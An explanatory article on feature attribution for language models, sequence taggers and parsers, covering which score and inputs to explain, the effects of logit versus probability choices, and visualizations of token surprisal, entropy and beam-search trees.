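# Explaining Sequence and Structured Prediction Models: Visualizations and Metrics Beyond Single-Label Classification

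## What these models output, and why they are harder to explain than a single label

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Researchers developed most of the standard methods on classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph or a film review and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier computes a number for that label, and an attribution divides credit for the number among the parts of the input.

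Many models return more than a single label. A language model writes a paragraph, a tagger marks every word of a sentence, a parser builds a tree, and a pose estimator finds the joints of a body in a photograph. The same attribution calculations work for all of them, but only after someone has chosen which part of the output to explain and a number to represent it. Most of the difficulty of choosing comes from the outputs themselves and would remain even with a perfect attribution method.

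### Three kinds of output

Language modelling is the task of predicting the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses a short translation as an example: the prompt asks for "The dog is black" in French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". By the time it reaches "noir", its input consists of the prompt plus "Le chien est", which it produced itself. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of such predictions:

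$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. The answer tokens to the right of a bar are the generated prefix, the tokens the model has already written when it makes that prediction.

Sequence labelling assigns one tag to every item in a sequence. A named-entity tagger, for instance, marks the names of people, places and organisations, and usually distinguishes the word that begins a name from the words that continue it. For "Washington Post reporters left", the correct tags are begin-organisation, inside-organisation, outside, outside. With four entity types, there are nine possible tags: two for each type and one for words outside any name.

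Structured prediction is the wider term for tasks whose output has several parts that must fit together. It includes tagging when some combinations of tags are not allowed, and dependency parsing, which builds a tree by linking each word to its head, the word it modifies or completes. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "I saw a cat with a telescope", where the head of "with" is "saw" because the telescope is used for seeing. Replacing "a telescope" with "a tail" changes the head to "cat".

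The number of possible answers grows quickly with the length of the input. A sentiment classifier might choose between two labels. Nine tags over ten words allow $9^{10}$ tag strings, about 3.5 billion, including illegal ones. The seven words of the telescope sentence allow $7^6$, or 117,649, different trees if any word may be the root and links may cross. These are too many alternatives for a person to inspect the score of each, as one can with a classifier's labels.

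### Attribution on an ordinary classifier

A model takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. The score is often a logit, the raw number a network computes before it converts its outputs into probabilities. An attribution method returns a number $R_i$ for each input feature $x_i$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common methods in this notation. Three of them matter most for text.

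Occlusion takes one feature away and measures the change in the score:

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]}),$$

where the subscript means that a zero has replaced feature $i$. On text, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea by erasing words and measuring the difference in the log-likelihood of the correct label. The appeal is that every score is an actual change in the model's output. The price is one extra run of the model per feature, which becomes slow for long inputs. The result also depends on how much one removes at a time: in an image example from Ancona and colleagues, the attributions settled on the main subject only when the grey patches covering parts of the picture were fairly large.

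Gradient times input avoids the repeated runs. The gradient of the score with respect to a feature measures how fast the score changes as that feature changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more, so one takes the dot product of each embedding with its gradient to get one score per token. A single forward and backward pass gives all the scores. However, a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat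 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient times input score for $x$ is also zero, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the repair, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

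The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings made of zeros. In the previous example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In general, the scores sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the method replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

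These methods disagree even on a classifier, and the disagreement need not be an error, because each result can be correct for the comparison it makes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly between the two factors with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, but gives it all to $x_2$ with a baseline of $(1, 0)$. Occlusion with zeros would give each factor a full 1, since removing either one makes the product zero, and the scores would then sum to twice the output.

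All three methods start from $S_c$. Sarpong and Commey's survey still defines the model under study as a function that returns one real number, which for a model with many classes is the logit of one class. The 2017 paper *Contextual Explanation Networks* notes that LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour near a given input, handles single-number outputs easily, but that using it on structured outputs is "non-trivial".

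### What breaks when the output has many parts

Explaining a sequence model's output requires choosing which score to explain. For "Le chien est noir", the target could be the log-probability of "noir", the log-probability of the whole sentence, or the gap between the score of "noir" and that of another adjective. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, note that with structured outputs one must decide how to explain a prediction and also "what parts of it to explain". Their method, SOCRAT, explains a prediction with groups of linked input and output tokens. This choice has no obvious default for a paragraph of text, whereas a classifier's user can default to the predicted label, even though they could also ask about other classes.

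An answer with many tokens can still be given a single score. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and attributes the sum, which lets any explanation method for classifiers run unchanged. But a word's opposing effects on different tokens can cancel in the sum. Integrated Gradients is linear in the target score, so with the answer held fixed, a prompt word's attribution for the sum is the sum of its attributions for the separate tokens. A word that raised the log-probability of one token by 2 and lowered that of another by 2 gets a score of zero, the same as a word that had no effect.

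The alternative is to keep the scores separate, which produces an attribution matrix with one row per output token and one column per input token. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software library for explaining text generation, contrasts this matrix with the single score per input token that classification yields. A classifier given a 200-token input yields 200 scores, while a language model that answers a 200-token prompt with 100 tokens yields 20,000 prompt-to-output scores, plus another 4,950 if one also scores the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones.

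Occlusion can compute such a matrix with relatively few runs of the model. One run over the prompt and the finished answer gives the probabilities of all 100 answer tokens, so 200 more runs, each with one prompt token occluded, fill in the 20,000 entries. Integrated Gradients needs separate gradients for every answer token, which comes to 5,000 backward passes at 50 steps. With either method, 20,000 numbers are too many to read, so whoever turns them into a readable picture has to choose which to leave out, and that will be most of them.

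The parts of an output also depend on one another. In "Washington Post reporters left", the tag of "Washington" depends on the tag of "Post", because if "Post" continues the name of an organisation, "Washington" must belong to that name too. More generally, Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2022) explain in *SOInter* that an input feature may play no direct part in computing one output variable and still change its value through the others. They conclude that the importance of a feature for one output should include its effects on all the outputs correlated with it. One can still legitimately apply an ordinary attribution method to a single tag and ignore the rest, but this can miss the word that determined the tag.

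An attribution for a single score can miss the reason for a model's output because a decoding step turns the raw scores into the final answer. Suppose a tagger gives "Washington" a score of 2.0 for begin-location and 1.5 for begin-organisation, and gives "Post" 2.0 for inside-organisation and 0.5 for outside. Taking the highest-scoring tag for each word would pair begin-location with inside-organisation, which the tagging rules forbid. A search over legal pairs chooses begin-organisation plus inside-organisation, which totals 3.5, over begin-location plus outside, which totals 2.5. "Washington" therefore gets the tag with its second-highest score. An attribution for that 1.5 does not explain why the tag was chosen, because the choice depended on the score of "Post". If the inside-organisation score for "Post" had been below 1.0, the search would have returned a location.

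The search also causes a technical problem because its output is discrete. Small changes in the scores usually leave the tags unchanged and occasionally flip one, so the gradient through the search is zero almost everywhere. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients therefore apply only to scores taken before the search. Occlusion can run the whole system, including the search, but if it looks at the final tags, it records only whether a tag flipped. Classifiers also decode, in a sense, by picking the highest score, but this step is so simple that explaining the winning score comes close to explaining the choice. Sarti and colleagues list large vocabularies and complicated decoding among the reasons attribution methods were slow to reach text generation.

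Language models add a further complication because a generated token is both an output and an input. An attribution for "noir" may give much of the credit to "Le chien est", since these words make a French adjective likely as the next token. But a reader who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from should be pointed to "black". Nguyen argues that attribution to the generated prefix can be correct and still answer a different question from the one the reader asked. His "Attribution Contract" lists the choices that define the question.

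In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe that each step of generation is a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token every time, so any method for classifiers can explain a single step. The difficulty is in combining the steps. They describe a common practice, which is to compute scores for each output token of interest, discard the scores that fall on earlier generated tokens, and add up what remains on the prompt. Consider a model that works through a sum, writes "3 + 4 = 7", and finishes several lines later with "The answer is 7". Suppose nine tenths of the attribution for that final 7 falls on the 7 it wrote before, and one tenth on the prompt. Discarding the generated part leaves only the tenth, and the explanation no longer shows how the 3 and the 4 in the prompt led to the answer.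 Walker and Ewetz are promoting their own remedy, but this omission results from discarding the scores, whether or not their remedy works.

In Walker and Ewetz's formulation, the model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different text on the next run. If every token of a 100-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce that exact answer about once in 38,000 runs. An attribution computed for one answer explains only that answer, which may not be typical of what the model writes.

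Random sampling also complicates the obvious check, which is to delete an apparently important word from the prompt and compare the outputs. If the model writes a new answer, both the deletion and the sampling contribute to the difference. Nguyen recommends instead computing the probability of the original answer under the altered prompt, and treats the new answer as evidence on a different question. Nguyen's own experiments remove the randomness by always picking the most probable token, but the resulting explanation is of an answer that users of a sampled system might never see.

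Deleting a word can also change the correct output, a problem that more careful sampling cannot fix. Removing "Post" from "Washington Post reporters left" gives "Washington reporters left", where "Washington" is a place. If the tagger's score for an organisation then drops, the tagger is behaving correctly. The problem is worse for parse trees. Without "telescope", the example from Yin and colleagues becomes "I saw a cat with a", which has no sensible parse, and without "with", the link to be explained no longer exists. Deletion can cause the same problem for classifiers, since removing "not" from a review can reverse its true sentiment. Sundararajan and colleagues also worried that a network's score might fall on altered images simply because it had never seen anything like them in training. But the correct output changes far more often in parsing, because deleting a word always removes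 a node from the tree, while most reviews keep their label.

Yin and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why researchers so often test explanations only on text classification. The other is that when the output is a structure, there is no obvious number to explain, so a token's contribution is hard to define. Both reasons seem right, and together they explain why good results on classification are weak evidence about parsers or taggers. Yin and colleagues did not solve the general problem either. Their parsing experiment covers only where a prepositional phrase attaches, so they did not have to explain a whole tree.

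In 2025 and 2026, researchers still described difficulties in explaining generated text. Walker and Ewetz object to explanations that leave out the influence passing through earlier output. Nguyen contrasts a classifier, which has one output to explain, with a generated token, which is both output and input, and reports that many methods for language models don't state which question they answer. For tags and trees, the clearest statements are older, from 2017, 2021 and 2022, so they are weaker evidence of what researchers in those areas now find hard. But the obstacles they describe come from the form of the output, so they would remain even with a more accurate tagger or parser.

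## Fixing the question: which score, which output and which inputs

The Attribution Contract that Nguyen proposes is a list of five choices to write down before computing anything. In his order their initials spell SCOPE:

- the score, which is the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability;
- the conditioning, meaning whatever stays fixed: a fixed token remains in the model's input at its real value, but the attribution method never alters it;
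- the output of interest, which may be one token, a sentence or an unfinished draft;
- the process by which the model generates, for instance left to right, one token at a time;
- the eligible inputs, which are the ones that may receive credit.

The score and the output are separate choices. The single token "noir" has a logit, a log-probability and a probability, and each can lead to a different ranking of the input words. Conditioning and eligibility overlap, since a token that stays fixed can't receive credit. But one can also exclude a token from credit without fixing it, by letting the method alter it along with all the others and then discarding its credit. For some methods, this gives different results from fixing the token.

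### Three questions about one French word

Take the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir", and the last word, "noir".

The local next-token question is which available tokens helped the model predict "noir". The score is $\log p(\text{noir} \mid x, \text{Le chien est})$, where $x$ is the prompt. No input is held fixed, so both the prompt and the generated prefix can receive credit. In Nguyen's illustration, Integrated Gradients assigns most of the credit to "Le chien est".

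The prompt-conditioned question is which words of the prompt account for "noir", given that the model had already written "Le chien est". The score and the output are the same as before, but the prefix stays fixed and only words in the prompt can receive credit. Most of the credit now goes to "black".

The span-level question is which words of the prompt account for the whole French sentence. The score is now the joint log-probability of the sentence's tokens, and again only the prompt can receive credit. With Integrated Gradients, this map is the sum of the prompt-conditioned maps for each token, so we would expect "dog" to gain credit through "chien".

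The prefix should sometimes be included. Sarti and colleagues describe a translation model that turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", with "zijn" (his) where the English has "her". In the scores for "zijn", the English word "teacher" received 0.03, while "leraar", the word for a male teacher that the model had already written, received 0.13. This weakly suggests that the masculine noun helped to produce the masculine pronoun, though "her" itself received 0.21. A map restricted to the English words would not have shown the score for "leraar". Their software library, Inseq, can include or exclude the prefix. They recommend including it in most cases and excluding it for tasks such as matching source words to their translations.

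### Credit on the model's own words

Confusing the local question with the prompt-conditioned one has practical consequences. In Nguyen's example, a practitioner's model summarises a document and inserts a fact that the document doesn't contain. The practitioner attributes the false token over the full input, which is the document followed by the summary so far. Most of the credit falls on the summary's preceding words and little on the document, so the practitioner concludes that the document did not contribute to the error and that the model produced it from its own text.

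Even when an attribution is accurate, credit on generated tokens doesn't answer a question about the prompt. Nguyen calls treating it as an answer the self-attribution fallacy. If a model summarizing a document writes "Paris" after "The company was founded in", those words get credit for making a place or a year likely, much as "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely. They don't explain why the model wrote "Paris", but a sentence in the document about a Paris office might. Crediting the earlier words suggests changing how the model generates text, while crediting the document suggests fixing a misleading passage in the source.

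To measure the document's influence, the practitioner should fix the summary up to the false token and assign scores only to the document's words. The scores then add up to the document's contribution given that prefix. Even if this contribution is tiny, a heatmap that scales its colours to the largest score will show some words brightly, so the practitioner should report the total next to the map. A simple check is to blank out the whole document, keep the summary's words as they were, and see how far the log-probability of "Paris" falls. If it hardly changes, the document mattered little at that step, though it may still have influenced the earlier words. Attribution graphs try to trace this indirect influence.

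Some researchers have used the division of credit between source and prefix as a sign of hallucination, with mixed results. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this division with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network while keeping its total constant, so that every token gets a share. In English-to-French translation, the source's share fell as the prefix grew and dropped sharply at the token that ends the sentence. A low share can therefore simply mean that the model is near the end of the sentence. When Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with random French text, the source's share was much lower at every position, even when the random text was a single token.

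Later work found both patterns. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) induced hallucinations by inserting a meaningless token into the prefix, and found that the model then largely ignored the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) induced them by altering the source, and found that the source's contribution was slightly higher than for correct translations, by about 0.1. The two results are compatible if the source's share depends on which part of the input was disturbed, but they show that a hallucinating model does not always neglect its source.

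### How much credit the prefix takes

Nguyen measured the shares in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public dataset of short factual questions, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline, to explain the logit of each answer token, then added up the absolute values of the scores in each part of the input.

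Under the local question, the generated prefix received 29% of the total on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the question) 10%. The remaining 36% went to template tokens, which mark where each turn of a chat begins and ends. Much of that fell on the marker at the start of the input, which language models tend to attend to heavily although it has no content. Excluding the template tokens would raise the prefix to 45% and the question to 39%.

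These percentages shouldn't be taken as fixed properties of language models. In a 16-token answer, the prefix grows from no tokens at the first token to 15 at the last, an average of 7.5. If the trend that Voita and colleagues saw in translation carries over, the prefix would have a larger share in longer answers. The percentages also use absolute values, so a word that made the answer less likely counts the same as one that made it more likely.

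Nguyen next held the prefix fixed and ran the attribution again. This removed the prefix from the map, but it also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The overlap between the two top fives was 0.56, so on average about two of the five tokens were replaced.

A small function shows how Integrated Gradients produces the reordering. Let the score be $ug + 0.8w$, where $u$ and $w$ stand for prompt tokens and $g$ for the generated prefix, all equal to 1 with a baseline of 0. If all three are eligible, the method raises them from 0 to 1 together and splits the product evenly, so $u$ gets 0.5, $g$ gets 0.5 and $w$ gets 0.8. If $g$ stays fixed at 1, $u$ gets the full 1 and overtakes $w$, which stays at 0.8. A prompt token that works together with the prefix therefore moves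 up when the prefix stays at 1 along the whole path.

Gradient times input and occlusion would show no reordering, because both already keep the prefix at its real value when they score a prompt token. Excluding the prefix only removes its scores from the list. The correlation of 0.63 is evidence about Integrated Gradients, and probably about other methods that alter many tokens at once, such as LIME. It also means that someone using Integrated Gradients can't answer the prompt-conditioned question by computing local attributions and discarding the prefix scores.

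### Logit, log-probability and probability

In a further test Nguyen kept the token the same and changed only the number that represented it. The rankings of the prompt tokens again disagreed:

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

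The last row is the most surprising. Taking a logarithm can change how attribution ranks the inputs, because that ranking depends on gradients, even though the logarithm never changes which of two output tokens is more probable.

Let $z_v$ be the logit of vocabulary token $v$, $p_v$ its probability, and $y$ the token to explain. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so that

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

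Differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y\, \nabla \log p_y.$$

The logit's gradient involves only the chosen token. The log-probability's gradient subtracts from this the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Suppose the model gives "noir" a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 over other French adjectives. The word "is" has a gradient-times-input score of 2 on the logit of every adjective, while "black" has a score of 1.5 on "noir" and 0 on the rest. For the logit of "noir", "is" therefore scores higher than "black". For the log-probability, "is" gets $2 - 2 = 0$, because raising every adjective's logit equally doesn't change their probabilities, and "black" gets $1.5 - 0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.6$.

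Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use the same algebra to point out that two networks can return identical probabilities and still have very different logit attributions. This is possible because adding one quantity to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a small alteration to an image classifier that badly distorted the heatmaps for its logits but left its probabilities and their heatmaps unchanged.

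The argument for the logit is that the other two gradients vanish when the model is nearly certain. If "noir" had a probability of 0.999, "black" would score $1.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0015$ with the log-probability but still 1.5 with the logit. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM (a heatmap method for image networks), and probabilities for methods that integrate along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse in tests on image classifiers. Methods related to Grad-CAM did better when explaining probabilities, and path methods did better when explaining logits. The choice still seems to be debated, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) says.

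At any one input, the gradients of probability and log-probability differ only by the factor $p_y$, which is the same for every input token, so gradient times input ranks the tokens identically for both. Occlusion also gives the same order from the largest drop to the largest rise. The two scores can again disagree under Integrated Gradients, because $p_y$ changes along the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose one word raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.05 in the first half of the path, and another raises it from 0.05 to 0.8 in the second half. The first word ranks higher by log-probability, which rises by 3.9 and then 2.8, but the second ranks higher by probability, which rises by 0.049 and then 0.75. In an example image from Lerma and Lucas, switching between the two scores made a barely visible difference to Grad-CAM and a visible one to a variant that integrates along a path.

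Some of the disagreement in Nguyen's table may be numerical error. Integrated Gradients is unstable on this model (the attributions often don't add up to the change in the score), so computing a ranking twice might not give exactly the same result. The formulas show that the three scores can differ, but how much they differ in other models is an open question.

Log-probability seems the best default score for generated text. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, and the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens sum to the log-probability of the whole answer. The difference between two tokens' logits is also unaffected by such a constant, which is one attraction of contrastive scores.

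A score can describe the whole output distribution as well as a single token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) apply the same gradient calculation to three scores. The first is the target token's logit. The second tracks the model's final hidden state along the direction in which a small change most alters the whole probability distribution. The third is the length of that hidden state, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks. The second score suits translation, where several next words may be equally good.

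To test them, Liu and colleagues blanked out the highest-scored tokens in six models and two datasets and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The scores for the whole distribution and for its sharpness beat the established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, although neither uses the correct token. Most of the margins were small. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model predicting the last word of a passage, the average change in log-probability was −1.32 for both scores, −1.30 for the target logit and −0.26 for randomly chosen tokens. Rankings built on different scores can therefore disagree about the order and still find tokens that matter about equally well, which somewhat tempers Nguyen's result.

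### A score for a whole answer

For an answer of several tokens, the usual score is the summed log-probability from the previous section, also called the sequence log-probability. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* applied it to more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 written explanations, so it is practical at scale. It is also the default in Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods. Users can supply the answer to be scored; otherwise, Captum scores the model's most likely answer (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*).

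In an example from Miglani and colleagues, opposing effects cancel in such a sum. The prompt says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL, and is a lawyer, and asks for his interests. The answer is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They scored each prompt feature separately for each interest. "Palm Coast" received 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking, a total of −0.07. "Lawyer" received 0.76, −0.20 and 0.03, a total of 0.59. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the city hardly mattered, although it had the largest effect on golf of any feature.

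Other researchers transform the sum. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide it by the number of tokens. This doesn't change any ranking within one answer, but it matters when comparing answers of different lengths. A fall of 5 is 0.5 per token in a ten-token answer and 0.05 in a hundred-token one. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for crediting the passages of a prompt, uses the log-odds of the whole answer, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. For long answers, this nearly equals the log-probability. The two differ by less than 0.0001 for a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The difference is much larger for a single confident token, where raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.1 to the log-probability and 2.4 to the log-odds.

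All of these need access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. When probabilities are unavailable, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and score its similarity to the original answer. As the previous section noted, a new answer is evidence on a different question. In their tests on summarisation and question answering, some similarity scores still led to explanations close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. They are therefore a reasonable fallback, as long as the similarity measure is reported with the explanation.

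### When the model doesn't write from left to right

Diffusion language models generate text by refining a whole sequence over many steps. Masked diffusion models start with blanks and fill them in, in no particular order, so there is no obvious next token to explain. Earlier drafts take the place of the generated prefix. For a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", Nguyen distinguishes three questions.

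The state-level question is which parts of the prompt and earlier drafts led the model to a given intermediate draft. The denoising-stage question is which step did most to commit the model to "Paris" rather than another capital. Because this question assigns credit to steps, answering it requires disturbing a step and running the rest of the process to its end, rather than deleting words. The prompt-to-output question is which words of the prompt led to the final text, much like the span-level question for an ordinary language model. It takes more computation to answer, because scoring the original text under an altered prompt means running the whole chain of steps again.

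Aswal and Hudelot describe their method in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) as the first concrete one for such questions. At a chosen step, it adds up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens that the model has filled in so far. It then applies Integrated Gradients between the network's internal activations with and without the prompt, keeping the filled-in tokens the same. This doesn't exactly match any of Nguyen's three questions. The target is an intermediate draft, as in the state-level question, but the earlier drafts get no credit. Nguyen says his list isn't exhaustive, and this is a sensible addition.

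The choice of score can make attributions zero. In a test in which the model judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, this happened at 22.3% of the steps, mostly early ones, because the model had not yet filled in any answer to score. Aswal and Hudelot also allow scoring a fixed target text, which avoids this problem but explains words the model may not have chosen. In a puzzle that required following a chain of facts, the credit for correct answers concentrated on the facts in the chain, well above a random comparison. These results all come from one small model adapted from GPT-2, and Aswal and Hudelot offer the method as a first check that takes little compute, to be used before more compute-intensive experiments.

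### Filling in the form

Nguyen's measurements are limited in scope. He used one attribution method throughout, on short answers to 120 questions, the number his computing budget allowed. The percentages and rankings above come from only one of the paper's two main models, OLMoE. He used the other, the diffusion model Steerling-8B introduced in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for a separate test of completeness. The small examples above are enough to show that the answer can change with the question, so the case for stating the question doesn't depend on these numbers.

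An attribution also depends on choices beyond these five. Sarpong and Commey list several, including the reference input, the path from it, and the way a method perturbs the input. For example, Miglani and colleagues let a user replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", so the resulting score measures the effect of "Palm Coast" relative to "Seattle". The form below therefore has a line for the comparison, and its entries are examples for the sentences used so far. In the parser column, "with" and its two possible heads stay fixed because the link in question disappears without them.

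| | Language model | Tagger | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in words | Which English words led to "noir"? | Why does "Washington" begin an organisation and not a location? | Why does "with" attach to "saw" and not to "cat"? |
| Output | The token "noir" | The tag of "Washington" | The head of "with" |
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Best legal total with an organisation there, minus the best with a location | Score of "saw" as head, minus the score of "cat" |
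| What stays fixed | "Le chien est" and the instruction to translate | No words; the other tags may change | "with", "saw" and "cat" |
| Process | Left to right, most probable token each time | A score for each word and tag, then a search over legal tag strings | A score for each possible link, then a search for the best tree |
| Eligible inputs | "The", "dog", "is", "black" | All four words | The remaining words, including "telescope" |
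| Comparison | All-zero embeddings | A placeholder in place of each word | Another word of the same kind, such as "tail" for "telescope" |

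## Displaying the model's own probabilities

Software can display a language model's token probabilities alongside the text without using an attribution method. These probabilities show where the output could easily have been different, but not which words of the prompt led to it.

### Colouring the text by surprisal or rank

The simplest display colours each token by its probability or by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability:

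$$s_t = -\log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Suppose a model continues "The company was" with "founded in Paris.":

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| founded | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| in | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Paris | 0.02 | 5.64 |
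| . | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Perplexity summarizes these numbers as 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. Here the average is 1.78 bits and the perplexity is about 3.4, as if the model had picked each token from 3.4 equally likely ones. Four tokens with a probability of 0.29 each would give the same result. Perplexity is useful for comparing how well two models predict a text, but here it hides the one token worth inspecting, "Paris", which accounts for 79% of the total surprisal.

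A colour scale can also hide differences. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing language models, uses five colours, from dark green for probabilities of 0.8 and above to red for those below 0.2. It would colour "Paris" red, and would use the same red for probabilities of 0.19 and 0.0001. A scale based on surprisal would separate these two, at 2.4 and 13.3 bits.

Models also split many words into several tokens, and the display needs one colour per word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) averages the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, while *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) gives the word the uncertainty of its most uncertain token. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.99 and 0.99, averaging gives the word a probability of 0.37, far above the 0.05 of its first token, because the last two were easy to predict after the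 first. Using the most uncertain token seems better for finding doubtful names.

A rank display instead colours each token by its rank when the whole vocabulary is ordered by probability. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, used green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. They wanted to help people recognise machine-written text, which the ranks can reveal because human writers used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as GPT-2 did. When 35 students judged whether texts were written by a person, they were right 54.2% of the time without the colours and 72.3% with them. The students always saw the plain texts first and had a short tutorial in between, so practice may explain part of the gain. The result also applies only to judging who wrote a text, not whether it is true, since a green word can be false.

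### Top alternatives and entropy

Two tokens can have the same surprisal even when the model's probability distributions at their positions are very different. Suppose the model gives "London" 0.97, "Paris" 0.02 and "Rome" 0.01 at one position, and gives fifty cities, including Paris, 0.02 each at another. If it writes "Paris" at both positions, the surprisal is 5.64 bits each time. At the first position, random sampling picked "Paris" over a far more likely word, which is a good reason to check it, whereas at the second no other word was more likely.

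A list of the top alternatives shows this. GLTR and LLM-FACETS both display one when the reader hovers over a word. Readers can also look there for a foil, the alternative output in a contrastive explanation. The list can mislead because it shows single tokens, and a token such as "19" could begin any year of the last century. A short list may also cover little of the probability. In the second case above, the top five cities together have only 10%.

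Entropy summarises the whole list in one number, the average surprisal of the tokens the model could write next:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

Entropy is 0.22 bits in the first case and 5.64 bits in the second. A strip of bars or coloured cells, one per position, shows where the model had many options. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing the outputs of two models, draws entropy as a three-dimensional landscape and labels the five highest peaks.

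Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. If the model strongly favors a few tokens but sampling picks one with a probability of 2%, an entropy strip will still show a low value at that position. Showing surprisal and entropy together avoids this problem. If both are high, the model had many options, while high surprisal with low entropy means that it wrote a token it would rarely write there.

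### Beam-search trees

A list of alternatives for the next token doesn't show how the output would have continued after each one. Beam search is a decoding method that follows several possible continuations at once. With a width of 2, it extends the two most probable unfinished outputs by each possible next token, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and keeps the two results with the highest products.

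*generAItor* (2024) draws this search as a tree. The width and label of each edge show the probability of a token after its predecessor, and a marker shows where the most probable candidate ends. Users can see which phrasings competed and at which word they diverged. According to *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023), Lee and colleagues built a simple version for machine translation in 2017, and Seq2Seq-Vis followed in 2018 to help users find translation errors.

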